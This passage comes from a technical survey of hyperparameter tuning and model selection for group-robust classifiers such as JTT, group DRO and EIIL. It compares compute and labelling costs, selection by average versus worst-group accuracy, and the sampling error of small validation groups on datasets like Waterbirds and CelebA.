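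The chance that $n$ random draws include at least one of the best 5% of combinations is $1-0.95^n$, which is 56% for 16 draws and 92% for 50. This chance doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters, which makes random search attractive for methods that have many. But if a method works well with only 1% of its combinations, 16 draws will include one of them only 15% of the time.

The same budget can therefore cover very different shares of two methods' grids. The values that Idrissi and colleagues allowed on Waterbirds give 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for JTT, so 50 draws cover nearly half of ERM's grid and less than 3% of JTT's. None of the three studies was designed to compare random search with grid search, so they don't show how the choice affects WGA.

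Gardner and colleagues ran full grids in their study of tabular data. The grid for their plain neural network had 405 hyperparameter combinations. Group DRO added four step sizes for its group weights, which brought the total to 1,620. DORO, a variant of DRO that also discards likely outliers, instead added six values for the size of the tail and five for the share of outliers to the original grid, which brought the total to 12,150. The study left out full sweeps of DORO on its census datasets because of the cost. At the assumed prices of $7.20 an hour for a GPU machine and $3.07 for a CPU machine, the 58 GPU-days for one robust method cost about $10,000, and the one-day XGBoost search cost $74.

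### The 100-fold cost of tuning group inference

Joshi and colleagues report that model selection takes about 100 times more computation for methods that infer groups than for other methods. They explain that testing each combination of settings requires inferring the groups, training a model on them and measuring its worst-group accuracy on validation data.

That explanation accounts for only part of the factor. Training two networks instead of one at most doubles the computation. The number of settings adds more. On SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of birds and dogs with four classes and eight groups, the grids for EIIL and SPARE have 128 combinations each, while the grid for group DRO has nine. Even so, training twice for each of 128 combinations takes only about 28 times as much computation as nine single trainings. The difference should have been smaller in the benchmark, because Joshi and colleagues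 drew 16 combinations for every method. The inference step probably doesn't explain the rest, since *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* found that ordinary training took most of EIIL's time on a dataset of skin images.

Joshi and colleagues don't define their unit of computation in their text. They also use the factor of 100 for a second comparison, which fits their numbers better. They propose judging the inferred groups directly, without training a final model each time, and estimate that selection then takes about 100 times less computation. The table shows how many epochs each stage took with the settings they selected.

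| Dataset | Final model | JTT, first stage | SPARE, first stage | EIIL, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 300 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| CelebA | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UrbanCars | 300 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 100 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| SpuCoSun, slow version | 40 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SpuCoSun, fast version | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The final model trained for 5 to 300 times as many epochs as the first stage, and 88 times as many on average. Not training a final model for a first-stage setting therefore plausibly reduces the compute for that setting by a factor of about 100. This factor is a poor guide to how much more compute it takes to tune EIIL than group DRO. The reduction is also far smaller for JTT on Waterbirds, where the first stage takes 60 epochs.

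### Scoring the inferred groups

The shortcut treats group inference as a classification problem of its own. Within each class, the examples with the usual spurious attribute form the majority and all others form the minority. Let $z_i$ record which of the two a validation example belongs to according to its group label, and let $\hat z_i$ be the method's guess. Group inference accuracy over $m$ validation examples is

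$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[\hat z_i=z_i].$$

The guesses come from running the first stage on the validation set:

- For JTT, the identification model classifies the validation examples, and those it gets wrong count as the minority.
- EIIL splits the validation set in two without indicating which part is the majority, so the score uses whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy.
- For SPARE, the score tries each cluster in a class as the majority, merges the others into the minority and keeps the best result.

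The user then trains final models only with the best-scoring groups. On UrbanCars, SpuCoAnimals and SpuCoSun, Joshi and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the quality of the inferred groups and the final model's test WGA. The correlations were slightly weaker for SPARE, possibly because SPARE balances its clusters separately, while the score merges all but one of them.

A strong correlation can come mostly from the difference between terrible settings and decent ones. Users need to know the selection loss, which Joshi and colleagues don't report.

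The mix of groups in the validation set also matters. On SpuCoAnimals, 2,000 of the 2,100 validation examples belong to a majority, so a method that assigned every example to a majority would be 95% accurate. Joshi and colleagues therefore also computed precision, the share of examples identified as minority that really are, and used the lowest value across classes. Accuracy was more useful than precision on the datasets with balanced validation sets.

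JTT needs another check, because its score uses mistakes on validation data while its error set consists of mistakes on training data. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that an overfitted first stage can ruin the second. An overfitted first-stage model has a nearly empty error set, but it may still get a good score if most of its validation mistakes are on bias-conflicting examples. Counting the examples in the error set reveals this problem without group labels.

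The second stage still has its own settings, so the saving on a whole search is smaller than 100-fold. EIIL's 128 combinations on SpuCoAnimals pair 32 first-stage configurations with 4 second-stage ones, so with the shortcut a user trains 4 final models instead of 128. SPARE has 16 first-stage and 8 second-stage configurations, so the number falls from 128 to 8. In the worked JTT example, choosing the best identification length for each optimizer setting reduces the number of final models from 192 to 48 and total training from 58,560 epochs to 15,360.

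### Other ways to save

A user can also avoid retraining the whole network for each setting. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) trains one network with ERM, stores each example's features, and refits only the final linear layer. Each further setting then requires only a small linear fit. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, also limit the search to the last layer, including how many high-loss and low-loss examples to fit it on. Both works evaluate the result by WGA. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) retrains the last layer without any tuning.

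This saving depends on the features being good enough. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing only the classifier clearly raised WGA on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlations or class imbalance, but gave no gain where the main problem was rare attributes.

Tuning the two stages separately leaves far fewer settings to test than tuning them jointly. With 16 settings for each stage, a joint search has 256 combinations to test, while separate searches have 32 settings in total. Nguyen and colleagues choose the first-stage network by average validation accuracy alone, then retrain its last layer with group DRO on a separate part of the data. They report that the last layer needed little further tuning, while group DRO on the full network required a search over regularization strengths. Retraining only the last layer also gave higher worst-group accuracy on most datasets,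 though not on CivilComments.

Each run can also use less data. Idrissi and colleagues tested a method that randomly discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, which leaves 224 training images on Waterbirds. They measured 5 minutes per epoch with this method, 39 with group DRO and 74 with JTT. Its average WGA over the four standard datasets was 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO. The method needs group labels for the training set.

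Some settings aren't worth searching. Gardner and colleagues fixed the batch size for their neural networks after finding that varying it added a lot of computation but made no difference to performance.

A search can also stop poor runs early. If 64 runs train for 75 epochs each and only the best 16 continue to 300, the search takes 8,400 epochs instead of 19,200. But settings that learn slowly look poor at first, so stopping early might eliminate the low learning rate that suited JTT and group DRO on Waterbirds.

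### The cost of labels

Computing is only part of the bill, because validation WGA and group inference accuracy both require group labels. If a final model costs $c_{\text{run}}$ to train, including its first stage, and a label costs $c_{\text{label}}$, the total for $N$ models and $m$ labelled examples is

$$C=N\,c_{\text{run}}+m\,c_{\text{label}}.$$

If a label costs 10 cents, labelling the validation set costs $120 for Waterbirds and about $2,000 for CelebA. The user pays this once and can use the labels to tune any number of methods, but each new method needs its own search. A smaller labelled set may be enough. Liu and colleagues got good results from JTT on Waterbirds with 119 validation examples.

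On a small dataset, it can be cheaper to label everything. Labelling the Waterbirds training set would cost another $480 at the same price, and group DRO could then use the labels directly. The 76 GPU-days of the JTT search would cost about $3,600 at $2 an hour. On CelebA, labelling the training set would cost more than $16,000, so a search with a method that infers groups is more likely to save money there.

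## What happens when average accuracy chooses the model

A user without group labels can always fall back on average validation accuracy as the selection criterion. But this number hardly changes when the worst group improves. If $\Delta_g$ is the difference between two candidates in accuracy on group $g$, the difference in their average accuracy is

$$\Delta\mathrm{Avg}=\sum_g p_g\,\Delta_g .$$

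Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, and landbirds on land make up 73%. If the validation set has the same mix, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6% (the worst-group accuracy of ERM) to 86.7% (that of JTT) adds only 0.16 points to the average, and a loss of 0.23 points on landbirds on land cancels it. In a validation set of 1,199 images, the improvement amounts to two more correct answers among 14 waterbirds on land, which two more mistakes among 875 landbirds on land would offset.

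Robust methods usually lose more average accuracy on the large groups than they gain on the small ones. On Waterbirds, JTT's average accuracy was four points lower than ERM's. On CelebA, raising accuracy on blond men from 47.2% to 81.1% adds 0.3 points to the average, but JTT's average was still 7.6 points lower than ERM's. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would have picked ERM on both datasets.

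### The same methods tuned by two criteria

Liu and colleagues took three methods that train without group labels and tuned each one twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by validation WGA. The table shows the test WGA of the selected models.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for WGA | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
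| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Tuning for average accuracy lowered JTT's WGA by 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and LfF's by 53 points on CelebA. Every model tuned this way had a lower WGA than ERM, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. But that comparison favours ERM, because Liu and colleagues selected their ERM models by WGA. The ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained with standard regularization are probably a fairer baseline. They reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, within three points of JTT tuned for average accuracy.

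Tuning for average accuracy seems to have removed nearly all of JTT's benefit, which can happen because some of JTT's settings reduce it to ERM. Such tuning tends to select weak weight decay, which can leave the error set nearly empty.

Group labels in the training set don't solve the problem. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy (WGA) seven methods lost when their settings and stopping epoch were chosen by average validation accuracy. The table gives means over the four standard datasets. The third column of numbers is the reported loss, and the second is calculated from the first and third.

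| Method | Group labels in training | WGA, selected by validation WGA | WGA, selected by average accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class balancing by sampling | No | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class balancing by discarding | No | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group balancing by sampling | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
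| Group balancing by discarding | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

The selection criterion also changes which method looks better. Selecting models by validation worst-group accuracy put JTT slightly ahead of ERM, while selecting them by average accuracy put it 3.5 points behind.

In the table, ERM selected by WGA reached 73.5% using group labels only in the validation set, while Group DRO selected by average accuracy reached 65.6% using them only in the training set, which is several times larger. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and much less for training.

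Group balancing by discarding lost the least. It trains on equally many examples from every group, so the spurious attribute no longer predicts the class in its training data, and none of its settings should produce a model that relies on that attribute. Group DRO can still end up close to ERM if the network fits every example. This explanation fits a second test by Idrissi and colleagues, which allowed only weakly regularized models. In that test, group balancing by discarding lost 1.5 points of WGA and group DRO lost 10.3.

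Yang and colleagues cite a similar result from 2022, when Izmailov and colleagues reported that selection by average accuracy lowered WGA by over 20%.

The same problem arises when a user chooses between methods. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compares five methods on CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays. The classifier predicts whether an X-ray shows any finding, and each group is defined by the correct answer and the patient's race and gender.

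| Method | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.8% | 22.0% |
| JTT | 75.2% | 60.4% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 76.8% | 72.4% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 78.7% | 72.7% |
| Evidential Alignment | 79.9% | 73.6% |

The last three methods retrain only the final layer, and each weights or balances the data differently. Choosing by average accuracy means choosing ERM, with a selection loss of almost 52 points. Without ERM, average accuracy ranks the other four methods in the same order as WGA, so in this comparison it fails only because one candidate gets a high average by doing badly on a small group. But a user can't simply leave ERM out, because some settings of a robust method may behave like ERM.

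### Why validation accuracy favours the shortcut

*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan et al., 2024) gives two explanations for these failures. The simpler one is that validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious correlation, so a classifier that relies on that correlation does well on both. If any setting of a robust method produces a model much like one trained with ERM, that setting will probably have the highest validation accuracy, and the user will select it.

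The standard Waterbirds validation set avoids this flaw because it splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of it, about ten times their share of the training set. Building such a set requires knowing the backgrounds, so even an unweighted average over it uses group information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore weighted the groups by their shares of the training data when computing average accuracy. A user who sets aside a random part of the training data gets that mix automatically.

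Their other explanation concerns early stopping. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and tracked its validation accuracy separately for birds whose background matches their class and birds on the wrong background. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so this one began by relying on the background. Later in training, it had to rely on the background less to recognize birds on the wrong one. For several epochs, accuracy on those birds rose while accuracy on the other birds fell, and average accuracy dipped. Accuracy on the other birds then rose again.

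Average accuracy can fall while the model improves. In an example with invented numbers, birds on a matching background make up 95% of the data.

| Checkpoint | Matching background | Wrong background | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 99.0% | 50.0% | 96.6% |
| Later | 97.5% | 70.0% | 96.1% |

The later checkpoint is 20 points more accurate on birds against the wrong background, but its average accuracy is lower. A common form of early stopping ends training once validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs, then returns the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. If the dip in average accuracy lasts longer than that, training ends before the average recovers, and the user gets a network that still depends on the background.

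Training to the end and comparing every checkpoint would avoid stopping in the dip, but it wouldn't help with the shared bias, since the final comparison would still use average accuracy. The evidence for the dip comes from the training curves of one network on one dataset, so it is narrower than the evidence for the shared bias.

### The price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measure the cost of missing group labels with a ratio that they call the price of unawareness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of hyperparameter settings that a user tries, $\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)$ the test WGA with setting $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}}$ the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. Then

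$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}})} .$$

A price of 1, the lowest possible, means that choosing by average accuracy found the best setting. The numerator is the best test result among the candidates, so even a user with group labels in the validation set might not reach it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues leave out settings with a WGA of zero, because the ratio could otherwise be infinite.

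They also report the mean WGA over all the settings:

$$\mathrm{MMS}=\frac{1}{|\Gamma|}\sum_{\gamma\in\Gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma).$$

Mean model selection (MMS) is the expected WGA of a setting drawn at random, which makes it a useful baseline for a selection criterion. MaskTune, also in the table, hides the parts of each image that an ERM model relied on most and then trains the model further.

| Dataset and method | WGA, selected by accuracy | Price of unawareness | Mean WGA over settings |
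|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 44.9% | 1.03 | 27.2% |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 51.1% | 1.32 | 51.7% |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 44.5% | 1.36 | 49.6% |
| Waterbirds, MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 46.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 34.8% | 1.01 | 24.5% |
| CelebA, LfF | 40.0% | 1.68 | 45.6% |
| CelebA, JTT | 37.8% | 1.25 | 41.1% |
| CelebA, MaskTune | 37.0% | 1.07 | 29.9% |

The price converts directly into selection loss:

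$$\text{selection loss}=(\mathrm{PoU}-1)\times\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma_{\mathrm{acc}}).$$

For JTT on Waterbirds, the best setting reached about $1.36\times44.5\%=60.5\%$, so the selection loss was about 16 points. These conversions are approximate because the reported ratios are averages over three seeds.

The ratio and the loss can rank methods differently. The highest ratio in the study is 5.26, for LfF on a set of handwritten digits in which colour almost always indicates whether the digit is odd or even. The selected model had a WGA of only 3.0% and the best setting reached about 15.6%, so the loss was under 13 points. JTT lost more than that on Waterbirds, where its ratio was 1.36. Selection loss is easier to interpret, because the ratio becomes very large when the selected model has a very low WGA.

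A low price doesn't mean that a method works well, either. ERM's prices are close to 1 because even its best settings had a low WGA. A method with nothing to tune, such as Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' TAB, has a price of exactly 1 whatever its accuracy.

The last column of the table shows that for JTT and LfF on both datasets, and for MaskTune on Waterbirds, the setting with the highest average accuracy had a lower WGA than the mean over all settings. A user would have done better on average by picking a setting at random, though by only half a point for LfF on Waterbirds. For ERM, however, choosing by average accuracy gave much better settings than a random draw would have. Average accuracy may still be useful for ruling out settings with which the network learns very little.

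These figures probably understate the full effect of choosing by average accuracy. For every method except ERM and group DRO, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues fixed the learning rate and weight decay at the values that suited ERM, and they stopped training according to validation accuracy. The numerator is therefore the best result after average accuracy had already been used to make those choices. That may be one reason why the best JTT setting reached only 60.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Liu and colleagues, who also used a larger network. For CelebA, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained on just 15% of the usual images.

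For group DRO, the harm from choosing settings by average accuracy depends on the dataset. In the same study, group DRO tuned this way had a worst-group accuracy of 68.5% on Waterbirds but 85.7% on CelebA, not far below the 88.9% that Liu and colleagues list for it on CelebA.

### Changing the mix of groups used for tuning

Average accuracy is one of many ways to weight the groups in a selection criterion. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, varied the weighting with a single number $\alpha$:

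$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}} ,$$

where $p_g$ is the group's share of the training data. At $\alpha=1$ this is average accuracy under the training mix, and at $\alpha=0$ every group counts equally. Negative values give the smallest groups the most weight, while values above 1 exaggerate the bias of the training set. On CelebA, the group counts given earlier lead to these weights:

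| $\alpha$ | Blond men | Blond women | Women, not blond | Men, not blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 21.2% | 37.4% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 41.1% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 5.2% | 50.7% | 44.2% |

No value of $\alpha$ reproduces WGA exactly. A very negative $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the smallest group, which isn't always the one with the lowest accuracy.

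Shrestha and colleagues used each of eight methods, including ordinary training, to train nine models with different learning rates and weight decays. For each method, they then selected a model at each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2 and looked at how much the selected models varied in test accuracy. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men generally varied a lot, while mean accuracy on the other three groups varied less.

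Results on blond men varied most for three methods that use group labels in training: group DRO, RUBi, and a method that weights each example by the inverse of its group's size. RUBi gives more weight to examples that a second network can't classify from the spurious attribute alone. With a balanced tuning set, all three had a mean group accuracy about seven or eight points above that of ordinary training, but a user who tunes them on biased data may miss much of this benefit.

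Two other methods varied the least, but neither improved on ordinary training. A method that doesn't change the model will vary little, so low sensitivity to the tuning data is not by itself a reason to choose a method. LfF varied on all groups. With its published exponent of 0.7, it reached 86% on blond men but did badly on the other groups. Shrestha and colleagues got the best balanced accuracy with an exponent of 0.1.

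The CelebA results come from a single run per setting, so some of the variation may be chance. On the study's own dataset of digits with seven spurious attributes, however, one combination of learning rate and weight decay worked best for every method, and the others reduced accuracy on both large and small groups. The choice of tuning distribution matters less in such a case because all the criteria tend to favor the same settings.

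### Choosing by average log loss

Some users choose models by validation log loss (the average cross-entropy on the validation set) instead of accuracy. Log loss takes the model's confidence into account, but it is still an average over examples, so large groups count for more.

Mansouri (2026), in *Fisher-Glass Learning*, tested a selection rule on Waterbirds that was meant to do better than log loss without using group labels. The models were linear classifiers on the fixed features of a small pretrained network. Training added a penalty for relying on information that can't be separated from the background, and the task was to choose the strength of this penalty from five values, including zero. The rule had two steps:

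1. Keep the strengths whose mean validation log loss is within one standard error of the lowest.
2. Among these, pick the one that leaves the most background-independent information in a part of the data where such information is scarce. A search finds that part without group labels.

For all five training seeds, the rule picked the strength with the lowest log loss, so the second step never changed the choice. The table compares the result with three alternatives.

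| Choice of penalty strength | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (matched baseline) | 75.5% | 55.7% |
| Fixed at 0.03 | 76.6% | 51.5% |
| Rule without group labels, or lowest log loss | 77.5% | 43.1% |
| Highest validation WGA among the strengths kept in step 1 | 77.7% | 44.2% |

The rule raised average accuracy by 2.1 points over the matched baseline but lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.6 points (95% interval 3.7 to 21.6). Zero was one of the five candidates, so a user with group labels could have avoided the loss.

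In the last row, Mansouri used group labels to choose only among the strengths that had passed the log-loss filter, and WGA was just 1.1 points higher than with the rule. The filter had apparently removed the better candidates in most seeds. It is therefore better to apply group labels to the full list of candidates than to a shortlist based on average loss.

The drop occurred even with the standard validation set, which splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds. Landbirds still make up 78% of that set, so a model can lower its average loss by doing better on landbirds and worse on waterbirds. Mansouri doesn't report whether that happened here.

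This is weaker evidence than the results from Liu and colleagues or Idrissi and colleagues. Mansouri designed the analysis after seeing earlier test results, and the five seeds all use the same split of one dataset. The interval is also wide, so the size of the loss is quite uncertain.

### When the average is the safer criterion

Average accuracy works well for choosing a model when it rises and falls with worst-group accuracy (WGA). It did so in the tabular datasets that Gardner and colleagues studied, where the groups were defined without the class label.

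Tuning by an average can also work better when the user has very few examples. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on algorithms that must do well on many groups at once, compares tuning by total loss with tuning by worst-group loss. It uses synthetic data in which one candidate solution has the lower total loss and another has the lower worst-group loss. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning by worst-group loss improved performance on the worst group. With only 260 points, the Sleeping Expert algorithm could have a higher worst-group loss when tuned by worst-group loss than when tuned by total loss.

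The paper attributes this to noise in estimates of worst-group loss, which vary much more from sample to sample than estimates of total loss. The 1,199-image validation set described at the start of this section has the same problem. It contains only 14 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by seven percentage points.

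## Choosing with group labels: how many are enough

With group labels on the validation set, a user can score each candidate by its lowest accuracy in any group and keep the candidate with the highest score. This score, the validation worst-group accuracy (WGA), usually comes from one small group, which makes it noisy.

### The sampling error of one group's accuracy

Suppose a candidate would classify a share $p$ of all possible waterbirds on land correctly. Each such image in the validation set is then right with probability $p$, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong outcome is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent outcomes divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the measured accuracy is

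$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The table applies this to the standard Waterbirds validation set and to random subsets of it. The intervals assume 113, 23, 11 and 6 correct answers, the counts that give accuracies closest to 85%.

| Part of the validation set | Waterbirds on land | Standard error at 85% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 3.1 points | 77.9% to 90.0% |
| A fifth | 27 | 6.9 points | 67.5% to 94.1% |
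| A tenth | 13 | 9.9 points | 57.8% to 95.7% |
| A twentieth | 7 | 13.5 points | 48.7% to 97.4% |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples.

These are Wilson score intervals, which *meval* (2025), a toolbox for measuring performance by subgroup, also uses for accuracy. With measured accuracy $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

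The simpler Wald interval, $\hat p\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$, works badly for small groups. For 11 correct answers out of 13, it runs from 65% to 104%. A candidate with a true accuracy of 85% has a 20% chance of getting all of 10 examples right, and the Wald interval is then just the single point 100%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested Wald intervals for a different subgroup measure, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 examples and 95.6% with 200.

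Comparing two candidates can be easier than measuring either one, because both classify the same images. Only images that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share $d$ of the group's $n$ images and the candidates are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 133 images and $d=10\%$ it is 2.7 points, compared with 4.4 points if each candidate were tested on a separate set of 133 images. Sharing images only helps when both candidates have the same worst group. If one does worst on waterbirds on land and the other on landbirds on water, their worst-group scores come from different images, so the sampling errors don't cancel.

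### Two biases

Measured WGA tends to be too low for any single candidate. If a candidate's true accuracy is 85% in all four groups, its true WGA is also 85%. But the validation images in at least one group will probably be harder than usual by chance, and measured WGA is the lowest of the four measured accuracies.

The winning candidate's validation score is also biased in the other direction, upward. If 16 candidates have the same true WGA, the one with the luckiest validation score ranks first.

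Under a normal approximation, both biases are the same size for the same number of equally performing groups or candidates. The table shows the average shift, which is downwards for the minimum over groups and upwards for the maximum over candidates.

| Equal groups or candidates | Shift in standard errors | Shift with 133 examples at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.2 points |
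| 16 | 1.77 | 5.5 points |
| 64 | 2.34 | 7.3 points |

The upward shift is smaller in practice because the candidates are evaluated on the same validation images. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the shift is halved. The two biases partly offset each other, but they do not necessarily cancel.

The downward bias can also change the ranking, since it is larger for candidates with similar accuracy across groups. Suppose there are four groups of 133 validation examples each, and candidate A has a true accuracy of 85% in every group, while candidate B has 83% in one group and 97% in the others. A's true WGA is two points higher, but its validation WGA averages about 81.8%, compared with about 83% for B, so B tends to rank higher. Robust training aims for even accuracy across groups, so this bias slightly lowers the chance of selecting the kind of model the user wants.

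Bounds make this uncertainty visible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) computes an upper and a lower value for each group and takes the minimum of each over the groups:

$$\min_g\left(\hat p_g+1.64\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g}}\right),\qquad \min_g\left(\hat p_g-1.64\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)}{n_g}}\right).$$

Suppose a model correctly classifies 78% of 466 landbirds on water and 10 of 13 waterbirds on land, or 77%. The waterbirds have the lowest measured accuracy. The optimistic bound, 81.1%, comes from the landbirds, where there is solid evidence that the model is weak. The pessimistic bound, 57.8%, comes from the waterbirds, where 13 examples give very little information about the model's accuracy.

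### JTT with smaller validation sets

Liu and colleagues tested how much the size of the validation set matters. They tuned JTT by WGA on the full validation sets of Waterbirds and CelebA and on subsets of them. The table shows the test WGA of the selected models.

| Validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| A fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| A tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
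| A twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption says the drop at a twentieth of the validation set occurs on CelebA, but in the reported results it occurs on Waterbirds. A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is 60 images, about seven of which show waterbirds on land.

A twentieth of CelebA's larger validation set is still 993 images. But if blond men are as rare there as in the training set, only eight or nine of those images show one. The standard error is then nearly as large as on Waterbirds, yet WGA did not fall on CelebA. One possible reason is that CelebA had fewer candidate models. Liu and colleagues tried two training lengths for the identification model on CelebA and three on Waterbirds, and trained final models for up to 50 epochs on CelebA and 300 on Waterbirds. With fewer candidates, a bad model is less likely to score best through noise. The difference could also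 be luck, because the paper reports only one result for each size.

On CelebA, selecting with the full validation set also missed the best model. The model chosen with a twentieth of the data had a test worst-group accuracy 1.1 points higher, so the selection loss with full labels was at least 1.1 points.

Liu and colleagues expect JTT to do at least as well as ERM if the validation set is large enough, because JTT includes ERM as a special case. Even with 60 validation images, JTT reached 76.0%, compared with 72.6% for ERM.

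### Average accuracy plus a few group labels

A user who can label only part of the validation set can combine two numbers: average accuracy on all of it and WGA on the labelled part. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tests such a mixture. The paper introduces BR-DRO, a variant of DRO that can raise the weights of examples only according to a simple pattern in their features, which keeps it from singling out individual mislabelled images. For model selection, it takes a mean of average accuracy and WGA "weighted (by p)", where $p$ is the labelled fraction of the minority examples. The natural reading is

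$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{Avg}+p\,\mathrm{WGA}_p .$$

The table shows test WGA. The last column shows results when all the labels are used to select models by WGA, and the BR-DRO rows are for the version with a linear model of the weights.

| Dataset and method | $p=0$ | $p=2\%$ | $p=5\%$ | $p=10\%$ | WGA, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 62.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 86.6% |
| Waterbirds, CVaR DRO | 63.9% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 75.5% |
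| Waterbirds, LfF | 48.6% | 58.9% | 70.3% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Waterbirds, BR-DRO | 68.9% | 75.2% | 79.4% | 86.1% | 86.4% |
| CelebA, JTT | 42.1% | 68.3% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| CelebA, CVaR DRO | 33.6% | 40.4% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| CelebA, LfF | 34.0% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 77.4% |
| CelebA, BR-DRO | 55.8% | 63.5% | 74.6% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

With a tenth of the group labels, every method came within about two points of its result with all the labels. Even 2% of the labels, which on Waterbirds includes about three images of waterbirds on land, raised JTT's worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

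*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) splits the mean squared error of an estimate into its squared bias plus its variance. This partly explains why even three images help. The average accuracy of Liu and colleagues' ERM model has almost no variance as an estimate of its accuracy on waterbirds on land, but it is about 25 points too high. Accuracy measured on three such images is unbiased, with a standard error of 26 points. With four or more images, the direct measurement is the better estimate. Selection needs only the right order of candidates, so a bias that was the same for all of them would do no harm, but the bias is largest for models that rely on the shortcut.

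The weighting in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* is harder to explain. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues' ERM model had 95.6% average accuracy and 47.2% WGA, and their JTT model had 88.0% and 81.1%. At $p=10\%$, the formula gives ERM 90.8 and JTT 87.3, so it would select the model with the much lower WGA. The good results in the table suggest that few of the candidates resembled ERM or that the actual weights were different. It is safer to set the weight separately from the labelled fraction. With equal weights, JTT scores 84.6 and ERM 71.4. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) reports its results with equal weights.

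### When worst-group tuning backfires

The synthetic experiments at the end of the previous section come from *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026). In them, tuning by worst-group loss could backfire with 260 training points but not with 26,000. The task is to predict a number from a single input, and the groups are overlapping intervals of that input. The smallest group has values unlike the rest. Correcting the predictions for another group that overlaps with it lowers the total loss but can raise the smallest group's loss, so total loss and worst-group loss are lowest at different settings.

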